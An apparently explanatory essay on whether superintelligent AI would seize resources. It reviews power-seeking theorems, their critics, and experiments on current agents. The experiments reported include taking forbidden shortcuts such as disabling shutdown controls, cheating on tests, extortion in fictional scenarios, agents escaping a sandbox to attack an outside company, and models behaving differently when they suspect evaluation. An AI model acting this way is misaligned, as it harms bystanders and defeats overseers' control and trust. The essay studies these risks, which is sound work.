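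The phrase "a wide range of goals" also needs a definition. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online reference entry, considers most goals that someone could describe compactly. The theorems below use other definitions, and their results depend on the definition used.

### Stripping a region for resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model the universe as a set of regions, each of which can be in various states. At every step, the AI divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Actions can use up or produce resources, which can include technology as well as matter and energy. The AI's utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states, and it follows whichever plan gives the highest utility.

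Suppose nothing in the region where people live directly affects the AI's utility. Suppose also that the region offers a "cheap lunch", a course of action that replaces whatever it uses and produces something extra, as solar panels eventually generate more energy than it took to make them. If the extra resources would let the AI do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan exploits the region.

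A little concern for the region doesn't change this. Let Δu be the greatest difference that events in the region could make to the AI's utility. If u is the best it can do elsewhere without the region's resources and u* is what it could do elsewhere with them, every optimal plan exploits the region whenever

u* > u + Δu

The proof is only a few lines long, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the theorems will seem trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious. The theorems are also weaker than they may sound, because to "exploit" a region means to take at least one action that produces new resources. Putting a few solar panels in a desert would be enough.

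Their example, the Bit Universe, gives a more drastic result. Each region is a row of bits. The AI can burn a bit, destroying it to release one unit of energy, or use one unit of energy to switch a bit between 0 and 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, with the 1s in some regions counting for more. If it is indifferent to the human region and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns all the bits in the human region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it still leaves at most one 0 there, because it burns some 0s for the energy to change others into 1s. People who wanted a particular mixture of 0s and 1s would be disappointed in both cases.

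This AI always finds the best plan, faces no separately modelled rivals, and cares only about how things end up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could maximise so perfectly, and that their model can't be used to predict when a more limited system would start to behave this way.

### Counting reward functions

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) counts options instead of resources. Its agent moves among a finite number of states, receives a reward in each, and acts to get as much reward as possible. The paper defines the power of a state as the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, permanent shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other has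 a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

A claim is true for "most" reward functions here if, for any assignment of rewards to states, it holds in most of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards. If an agent must end up permanently in one of three states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. Shutdown gets the 3 in only two of these, so avoiding shutdown is best in the other four. With 1,000 alternatives to shutdown, all with different rewards, avoiding it would be best in 1,000 of every 1,001 cases.

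Their theorems generalise this. Roughly, if the options after one choice include a copy of the options after another, at least as many shuffles favour the first choice as the second. The shutdown result assumes that the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues apply it to Pac-Man, where most reward functions make it best for the player not to die immediately, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring system.

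They conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would take resources from others. Seeking more power, even as they define it, is also not always optimal. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner gives an example in which one choice leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The first choice is optimal with a probability of only one third, because for most reward functions it is a detour.

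### Ends and routes

Gallow objects that something can be worth having without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. A superintelligence might succeed more easily, but Gallow replies that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that the drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence without assuming something about its desires.

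Gallow then supposes that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In any single decision between two acts, these desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. This holds even if one of the acts is seizing the world's resources, because Gallow allows the AI to care about any difference between the two futures. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi may still prefer a future in which it keeps calculating to one in which it pauses to use humanity's atoms.

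Random desires do produce some biases. The AI is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In many cases, it is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them, and to choose acts that allow more choices later. If it were offered a different prize each day for 100 days, and taking one ended the game, there would be a 1% chance that it liked the first prize best, so it would probably wait.

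That last bias can work against survival. In another of Gallow's examples, the AI can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Since playing can lead to more choices, random desires make the AI more likely to play than to take the safe option. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either.

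In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the thesis. In his model, different choices can lead to the same final outcomes, and the agent's goals concern only those outcomes. If one choice offers every gamble over outcomes that another does, and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to take the first. If the first choice expands the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to take it, and would accept at least a small risk to do so.

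The disagreement is largely about whether an AI cares how it gets what it wants. If it cares only about the result, and can reach the same result whether or not it takes power, additional power can only help. If it also cares how it reaches the result, gaining power by overthrowing people changes what it gets. Most people care strongly about how they get what they want. Whether AI systems would depends on how people train them, which neither model represents.

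Tarsney accepts that real choices usually close off some possibilities as they open up others. He proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. His conclusion is stronger for an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, a position the ten-paperclip argument also assumes. In the extreme case, an agent that can bring about any outcome has every option that a weaker agent has.

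How much risk an AI would take to gain power depends on what it would get by cooperating with people. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to it, a failed takeover 0 and cooperation 0.6. It would attempt a takeover if its chance of success were above 60%. If people already gave it nearly everything it wanted, so that cooperation was worth 0.999, its chance of success would have to be above 99.9%. A superintelligence might have such a chance, but most weaker systems would not.

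### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) examines a six-step argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith argues that by 2070 it will be possible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals, and that people will have strong incentives to build them. In his view, aligned systems will be much harder to make than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use. He also argues that some misaligned systems will seek power over people, that this will grow until humanity is completely disempowered, and that this disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

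Thorstad distinguishes three claims that are easy to run together:

- Goal Realization: power would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

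The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because agents have several goals and may not sacrifice the rest for one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The third claim doesn't follow from the second either. Most people want some money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which often seek power without trying to destroy every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere.

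Proponents usually defend the third claim by arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad points out that an AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but almost harmless. The argument therefore requires an AI that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or one with another goal strong enough to outweigh that concern.

Defenders cite failures in training. One AI system, rewarded for reducing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand much better what people mean. That is true, but a system could understand morality well without being motivated by it.

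Thorstad also objects to using Turner and colleagues' theorems to support Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The theorems' main application is to avoiding shutdown, which could explain why an AI already trying to disempower people would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues also define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, which would be just as useful to an AI that wanted to save the whales.

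He then shows that the same counting can easily support the opposite conclusion. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, and we could make AI systems safe by telling them about it. A sophisticated AI might treat all these states as much the same, but then we shouldn't be counting states, and the argument about shutdown loses its support too.

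This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the theorem as a forecast, because the number of states depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It doesn't affect the ten-paperclip argument or the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, because these concern what a particular kind of goal implies and don't rely on counting goals.

The third objection is that shuffling an agent's values tells us little about how it will behave. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these two outcomes, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal. That doesn't mean he avoided crime by luck, and an AI with reasonably good training might not need luck to behave well either.

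Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, make the same point more generally. They argue that the relevant question is whether power would help with the goals that future systems actually have, and that human intentions, training material and technical limits will all constrain those goals. They also apply this criticism to Gallow, whose more reassuring results depend on random desires too.

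Carlsmith's argument avoids some of these objections. It requires only that some misaligned systems seek power, whereas Thorstad's third claim concerns a wide range of agents. If a single system could take over the world, it would matter little how many others did not seek power. Carlsmith also starts with systems that behave in unintended ways because of "problematic objectives", so he does not need to draw goals at random. He says that such systems will generally have incentives to gain power, "other things equal". That qualification leaves room for an AI with scruples like Thorstad's. Bales and colleagues report that Carlsmith puts the chance of disaster by 2070 at more than 10%, which is far from certain.

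Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals that training produces, and that very few of the goals it might produce would be best served by keeping people alive. Having several goals would not necessarily make an AI safe, because it could be satisfied with its progress on a hundred of them and still want every available star for another that has no upper limit. But one of the hundred might be a firm refusal to harm people, even for the sake of the other goals. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument therefore holds only if training leaves out any such refusal or makes it too weak.

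### What a theorem can establish when nobody knows the goal

No theorem can give the probability that a superintelligence would take everything, because that depends on which goals training produces. Treating all possible goals as equally likely is itself an assumption about training, and an odd one, since developers use human writing to try to influence those goals.

Theorems are more useful for identifying which goals would be dangerous. An AI would have a strong reason to take everything if it cared about results but not how it achieved them, looked far ahead, could always use more resources, and gave little or no weight to what happened to people. If it could also take the resources at little risk, it would do so. Anyone who argues that a real system would be safe has to say which of these conditions it fails to meet and why that would remain true as its abilities grew.

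### Would it leave people a share?

An AI could take almost everything and still let people live. The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that resources are so abundant that powerful AI systems would leave us alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that abundant resources elsewhere give an AI no reason to leave any on Earth. A square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre contains about 100 million joules. An AI indifferent to people would leave this energy alone only if the drawbacks of taking it outweighed the benefits.

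Trade could give the AI a reason to cooperate. The machine ethics writers J. Storrs Hall and Mark Waser have argued that cooperation is useful for nearly any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that this holds as long as the AI gains more from cooperation than from force. Suppose people can offer an AI goods worth 10 units, while their land and materials are worth 50 but would take 60 units of resources to seize. The AI will trade. If better technology lets it seize them with only 5 units, it gains 45 by force and no longer has a reason to trade.

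The other possibility is that the AI cares slightly about people. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might make an AI care about us roughly as much as we would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. We would not want them to die out if saving them were safe and took a trivial amount of resources. A superintelligence could support humanity very well with a tiny share of its resources.

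One reader responded with an analogy of Yudkowsky's. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. That is like giving away $45 from a fortune of $100 billion, and billionaires don't give us such sums just because they could. Others answered that billionaires do give money away, and that people spend some money on saving endangered species. Both sides accept that an AI would need a motive to give up even a small amount, but they disagree about whether an AI trained on human writing would have one.

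We can estimate how strong an AI's motive to spare humanity would have to be. Suppose the AI values using all the reachable stars for its own goal at 1, values each star equally, and values humanity's survival at k. On Bostrom's figure for the fastest probes, the solar system is one star out of 2 × 10^20, so the AI would give it up if k were greater than 5 × 10^−21. By Ord's estimate, about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies move out of reach every million years, or 2 × 10^−10 of them every year. If sparing the Earth delayed the AI's expansion by a year, k would have to be about 40 billion times larger.

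Even so, the AI would spare people if k exceeded about two parts in ten billion. An AI that cared less than that, or was in more of a hurry, might use up the Earth first. The essay suggests that it could scan people beforehand, or recreate humanity later from genetic data and old records. The author concedes that recreating humanity later would preserve a future for it, but everyone now alive would be killed.

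Another reader thought permanent disempowerment depended on a fragile balance, because an AI that cared slightly less would let people die out and one that cared slightly more would share power with them. But in this simple model, a very wide range of k leads to permanent disempowerment. If k is anywhere between two parts in ten billion and 1%, the AI would keep humanity alive but would never give up more than 1% of the stars. In practice, it would probably give up far less, because people need only one star to survive.

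A superintelligence that cared slightly about people could therefore save eight billion lives. But if value rises in proportion to resources, this would save almost none of humanity's potential. Those lives are still a very good reason to hope that it would care.

The result is different if the AI's goal is almost satisfied. Suppose the ten-paperclip AI has used the solar system's spare material to reduce its doubt to one in a trillion. All the remaining stars together can't raise its expected utility by more than a trillionth. If it valued leaving those stars to people at even a billionth, it would leave them all, unless it thought people were a threat to its paperclips. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible, with the same concern for people, would give up at most a billionth of the reachable stars. That is about 200 billion, slightly fewer than there are in the Milky Way.

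## Tests and observations of present AI systems

The theorems concern agents that maximise a utility function, so it matters whether real AI systems have preferences consistent enough to be described by one. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes, in both orders, and made each model pick the one it preferred.

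From the answers, they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for every outcome. According to their formula, the probability that a model prefers outcome x to outcome y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For instance, if the two averages differ by 1 and each outcome has a variance of 0.25, the model should pick the better one about 92% of the time. The better the formula predicts a model's choices, the more consistent its preferences are.

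Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models rarely contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Such cycles appeared in less than 1% of sets of three outcomes, compared with a quarter for a model that answered by flipping a coin. More capable models generally had fewer. Some of the preferences were alarming, including cases in which a model valued its own existence above human well-being. The researchers could also change a model's preferences, for example by retraining it to match the values of a citizens' assembly.

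Consistency doesn't make a model dangerous, though, since a perfectly consistent agent could rank human survival above everything else. The models also had to reply with a single letter, "A" or "B", and a model may not act on its questionnaire answers when it is carrying out a task.

### Drifting past the target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024, in four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps per model. After every step, the model received the full history of the run and a separate reward for each objective.

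Two of the simulations involved homeostasis, keeping a level near a target as the body does with its temperature. A model gained one point for each unit it consumed, but if the level was more than 10 from its target, the model lost ten points for every unit of distance. Both models largely succeeded when they had one level to manage, but with two they sometimes pushed one far past its target, often after dozens of sensible steps.

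In one run, GPT-4o mini consumed 15 units of a resource, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. At step 99 it consumed 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above a target of 100. It gained 325 points for that step's consumption and lost 109,840 for overshooting the target.

In another simulation, the model had to divide 10 units between two stores at each step. Additional units were worth less as a store grew, and the model lost points if the stores became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units sensibly for a few steps, but from step 11 it put everything into the first store, which ended with 1,076 units to the other's 154. At the last step, its 10 units earned less than 1 point, when they would have earned about 6 in the other store, and the penalty for imbalance was 460. A sentence in the instructions recommending balance improved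 the results but did not prevent such failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these runs to a paperclip maximiser. The runs do resemble one, but both models kept going even though they were plainly losing many points by doing so, and an agent that maximised its reward would have behaved quite differently. Bostrom's ten-paperclip AI, by contrast, keeps taking resources because it calculates that more will help.

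The researchers offer several possible explanations. A model may continue the pattern in its own recent answers instead of following its instructions, and 15, 20, 25, 30 is easy to continue. It may fall back on "more is better" when it is uncertain. Its training may have added different rewards together in fixed proportions, which often makes it best to pursue just one. Or a long, repetitive task may disturb the model's internal state.

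Imitation is probably the best explanation, because it also explains the opposite failure, taking too little. In the fourth simulation, GPT-4o mini had to harvest a resource that grew back. It settled into taking 2, 3 and 4 units over and over while the stock stood at its maximum of 20. By the simulation's formula, it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the stock, so its behaviour is hard to describe as greed. But imitation doesn't explain why the other runs began to escalate, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose maintain that the failures are too systematic to be merely a loss of coherence.

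Models also fail on long tasks in more realistic settings. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, describes a test called Vending-Bench in which models run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has a "meltdown" in some runs and rarely recovers. These breakdowns show no clear connection with how full the model's working memory is. Failures in the BioBlue simulations also began when working memory had plenty of room left.

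It is hard to tell how common the BioBlue failures are, because the researchers found them by reading logs and they published examples rather than overall rates. Newer models may also be steadier. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models managing a fictional hedge fund kept to their goal of maximising profit even under pressure to abandon it. But when they received the records of weaker models that had drifted from the goal, they often drifted too and failed to correct themselves, which again looks like imitation. Greater steadiness also has a drawback, because people would find it harder to redirect an agent that held firmly to the wrong goal.

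### Taking what the task needs

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested for instrumental convergence in ordinary office work. It gave models seven computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a cloud service was about to slow down because its budget was running out. The agent could ask for an extension or take credits from another team without approval. In another, the agent had to save an AI training run that was due to stop because of its cost. It could export the work with approved tools or disable the shutdown controls.

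The researchers wrote eight versions of each job and ran every version three times with each of ten models, making 1,680 runs in total. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about 57 of those 86 runs, and took the shortcut in 17% of their own runs. The other eight models together took it in about 2% of theirs.

In one version, the researchers blocked the official procedure so that only the forbidden shortcut could finish the job. This raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points compared with the ordinary version, or about 33 more cases in 210 runs. Telling the model that success was critical had no comparable effect.

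The models therefore seem to have taken forbidden resources mainly when they could not finish without them. According to the ten-paperclip argument, an agent will take extra resources even when the permitted route works, because they make success slightly more certain. The experiment showed little sign of this, but it was a weak test of unlimited acquisition, because the jobs were short and an agent had hardly anything to gain from surplus cloud credits.

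It is also hard to know why a model takes a shortcut. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues say that their label describes the action, not its cause. A model might take a shortcut because it reasons that it needs the credits, or because it learned in training that only finished tasks earn rewards.

Some earlier experiments produced more dramatic results, but they are harder to interpret. In one set, models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down while working on simple maths problems, but a later analysis attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. In another, models placed in fictional companies committed extortion or leaked information. A threatened AI and an incriminating secret are an obvious set-up for a story, so the model may have been playing a part. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues chose dull jobs with clear rules partly to avoid this.

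### Pursuing the score

An agent can also pass the check on its work without doing what the check was meant to measure. Researchers call this reward hacking or cheating. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how often agents do it. The tracker covers 20 models in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%.

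*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%. Gray Swan repeated each scenario only five times, so these figures are uncertain, and the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

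In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. This is infrastructure profusion on a very small scale. The agent did free up the space, but it caused harm by disregarding something the task's author had not thought to protect, or had assumed the agent would leave alone.

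Most cheating is closer to Bostrom's example of an AI that seizes control of its own reward signal than to his Riemann example. The Riemann AI wants the answer, whereas an agent that tampers with a test wants only to pass, or behaves as if it did. An AI that seizes its reward signal threatens the universe only if it also wants to protect the signal forever.

*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related distinction between an AI that wants a high reward on its current task and one that wants developers to keep deploying it, whatever reward it gets. The first would have no obvious use for a galaxy it could reach only long after the task was over, but the second might care about its position indefinitely. Both could cheat on the same test, so we can't tell from a cheating rate which of them we have.

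The rates also depend heavily on circumstances. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents in all. When agents learned that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Of those that saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated.

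The cheating carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a different problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen nothing. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The same sort of systems copied their own mistakes in the BioBlue simulations, and here they copied each other's, so a single agent's score may be a poor guide to how a large group of agents would behave.

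According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. Of the cases described here, this comes closest to Bostrom's concern, because a group of machines harmed outsiders while pursuing a high score. But people had set the agents' task, and nothing in Faisal's account suggests that the agents had a larger goal.

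Researchers have begun to trace where such behaviour comes from. Reinforcement learning trains a model by strengthening whatever behaviour earns a reward. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* reports that models trained this way on four games with hidden loopholes often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to get the highest payoff in a repeated game against a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray the partner and also became more selfish in unrelated tests, such as deciding how much money to share.

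These results support the worry that training can produce goals nobody asked for. They also count against the hope that a model's understanding of what people mean, which Thorstad appeals to, would be enough to make it behave as intended. But they don't establish that the goals become unlimited, since keeping more of the money in a sharing game is very different from wanting all the money there is. The low cheating rates for the best models also suggest that developers can reduce cheating considerably, at least in the situations that Gray Swan tests.

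### When a model suspects a test

Cheating is difficult to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable, and instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes the count more accurate, but it doesn't help if the agent behaves differently because it suspects a test.

Language models can reason about whether someone is evaluating them, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite studies in which models behaved differently when they did this. A model might behave better than usual because it expects an inspection, or worse because the situation seems artificial and nothing in it seems to matter. Making the tests more realistic reduces the problem, but more capable models will also be better at spotting any unrealistic details that remain.

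Reports from ordinary users describe situations that nobody set up as a test. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. The largest category is overeagerness, with 1,566 reports, while only 217 involve reward hacking. About 79% of the incidents caused no damage or only a recoverable loss, and 121 caused irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the complaints, and an AI program sorted them into categories. They can show which kinds of trouble occur but not how often, because there is no count of the tasks that went well.

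Good test results are weaker evidence than bad ones. If an agent deletes another team's file, we learn that it can behave that way. An agent that leaves the file alone may respect the other team, but it may also have noticed the test or had too little incentive to delete the file. A model can also pass by chance. One that cheated in 2.4% of runs would have about a 5% probability of completing 125 runs without cheating.

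An AI office assistant that misbehaves once in a thousand tasks may still be worth using, but a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage could cause an existential catastrophe by misbehaving once. If it already aimed to control the reachable universe before it gained that advantage, it would have a strong reason to pass earlier tests.

### The Riemann hypothesis after all

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines long, probably more Lean than people have ever written. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several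 checking programs had confirmed the proof.

AI has now helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the problem Bostrom's imaginary programmers wanted solved, without converting the solar system into computing hardware. The mathematician Alpöge worked with an AI model, Claude, and whatever computing the search required. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he began with a simpler version of the setting and steered the search towards a version that might let him combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

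The proof weakens Bostrom's account of how a machine would get such a goal. In his account, programmers build an AI only for the hypothesis. Claude's developers trained it for a great variety of work, and Alpöge brought it the hypothesis as one more task. Nobody had to write down everything else that people care about before Claude could start. Yudkowsky and Soares's worry still applies, because it concerns goals that training produces by accident, whatever tasks people later assign.

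Even here, mathematicians got only part of what they wanted, because for now they know that the hypothesis is true but not why. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version of the proof that humans could read. It passed 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

The proof does not test Bostrom's argument about what an AI would do after finding one. Several checking programs have accepted the proof, but the AI in his scenario could still treat the tiny chance that they all share a fault as a reason to build more computers. Mathematicians found the checks good enough and moved on, and Claude has given no sign of wanting to keep checking. But there is no reason to think that settling the hypothesis was ever Claude's final goal, and even if it was, Claude had no power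 to seize computers. Its behaviour therefore does not show that the scenario is impossible.

Williams asks whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". Mathematicians had failed to find one for 167 years, so it is evidence of how quickly AI's abilities are growing. It also shows that an AI can surpass every human at a famously hard problem while being nowhere near able to take over the world. In Bostrom's story, one machine gains both abilities together. If they arrive years apart, people will have more time to study systems that are brilliant at some things but can still be switched off, though each new ability would bring the systems they can test closer to the one they are worried about.

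## Thought experiments: would an AI's universe be worthless?

A misaligned superintelligence might fill a galaxy with paperclips, which seems an obvious waste. Or it might create something harder to dismiss, such as trillions of contented machines or a civilisation whose interests nobody on Earth could understand. Thought experiments about such futures can help us work out what, if anything, they would lack.

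### Whose values?

People who say that an AI would stop human values from being realised could mean that the universe would contain almost nothing people care about, which is the human-standards claim. They could also mean the impartial claim, that it would contain almost nothing worth caring about for anyone, human or not.

In one thought experiment, the universe is filled with aliens who live alone, without friendship, music or family life, but take intense joy in growing crystals. That universe would contain an enormous amount of joy, and it is hard to see why this joy should count for nothing because the aliens are not human. If it does count, the impartial claim would be false. Even the human-standards claim would be doubtful, since many people care about the happiness of strangers and could value the aliens' joy.

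Bostrom's phrase "humanity's axiological potential" fits both claims, because "humanity's" suggests value by human standards and "axiological" suggests impartial value. If only the human-standards claim is true, a takeover would be a terrible defeat for people, but an impartial observer might not think the universe had become worse.

The two claims also depend differently on what morality is. Moral realists believe that some things are good whatever anyone thinks of them, so they take the impartial claim to concern a fact that an AI might discover before we do. Anti-realists think that all standards come from creatures who value things. They can still accept a version of the impartial claim by applying their own standards without favouring their own species.

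Neither claim is about human survival. A commenter on the online post *Unpicking Extinction* points out that an AI could keep humanity alive and still make poor use of the universe.

### Leaving one thing out

In 2009, Yudkowsky argued that unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape the future, it will contain almost nothing of worth. He said he would have no problem with a galactic civilisation of beings unlike us who traded unimaginable goods and pursued aims he could never understand. But he thought such a civilisation would exist only if something aimed to create it, and an AI with the wrong goal would aim for something else.

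His central idea is that value is fragile. A goal system could include almost everything people care about and still ruin the future by omitting one thing. For instance, a mind with every human value except boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. A mind that cared about the feelings of love and discovery, but not about whether they reflected anything real, might spend eternity feeling that it had found the perfect partner. A mind that cared about everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them.

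Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent being need not get bored. A standard problem in AI is how a program should divide its time between exploring new options and exploiting the best one it has found. In his view, most ideal maximisers would explore for as long as it was useful and then repeat the best option over and over. Humans get bored and want novelty for its own sake, which he considers a peculiarity of our evolution.

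The argument depends on how the parts of value fit together. Suppose we score a future from 0 to 1 on variety (v), conscious experience (c) and contact with reality (r). If its value is the product

V = v × c × r

then a future that scores 1, 1 and 0 is worth nothing. If its value is the average of the three scores, the same future is worth two thirds of the maximum. Yudkowsky needs something closer to the product. That is plausible for consciousness, since variety seems pointless if nobody experiences it. It is less plausible for variety. A mind that never got bored would not suffer from repetition, and at least one reader of Yudkowsky's argument did not accept that endlessly replaying a wonderful experience would make the future worthless.

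The AI would also have to pursue its flawed goal very hard, an assumption Carlsmith has examined closely. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty will agree about nearly every ordinary choice. But if a very powerful AI searches all possible futures for the one that scores highest on one person's definition, it will probably pick a bizarre case that the other person would reject.

No such search is necessary with paperclips, because even a mild effort to make them produces nothing else that people want. But Carlsmith thinks paperclips may be a misleading example. Developers try to train AI systems to be helpful, harmless and honest. If a system learned a slightly distorted version of those virtues, it is much less clear how hard it would have to pursue that version before the result became worthless.

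Human disagreement also poses a dilemma. If slight differences in values are enough to ruin a future, a universe shaped by other people's values could be nearly worthless by yours, and humanity had less potential to lose than it seemed. But if human differences are tolerable because people share the important values, an AI that had learned those values from human writing might be tolerable too. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires the gap between people and AI systems to be much wider than the gaps among people. He believes it is, because people share an evolved psychology that an AI would lack, but the thought experiment cannot confirm this claim about how minds develop.

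He has also suggested that a fairly short list might be enough. In another essay, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and wrote that we might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three.

### A universe of pleasure circuits

Suppose an AI arranges all the matter it can reach into the smallest circuits capable of intense pleasure. The circuits have no memories, plans or awareness of one another. The term for such matter is hedonium.

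Hedonists believe that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and suffering the only thing bad in itself. For them, this universe would be close to the best possible, and an ordinary human future would waste most of its energy. *Morally valuable post-human futures?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports that some members of the movement see such futures as highly positive and that some even think people should aim for them.

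Most people find the idea appalling. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a related case, a machine that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we do. If so, hedonism leaves out some of what matters to us.

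But that does not make the pleasure circuits worthless. Suppose pleasure accounts for only 1% of what makes a human life good, and the circuits produce 10,000 times as much pleasure as people do from the same energy. If the parts of value simply add up, the universe of circuits is worth 100 times as much as a human one. To call it worthless, someone has to say, as Yudkowsky does, that pleasure counts for little or nothing without the other parts.

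Bostrom's largest estimates of what humanity could lose depend on the assumption that the value of similar lives adds up, so anyone who accepts them cannot object that the circuits are all alike. They have to object instead that a moment of pleasure in a tiny circuit falls too far short of a life.

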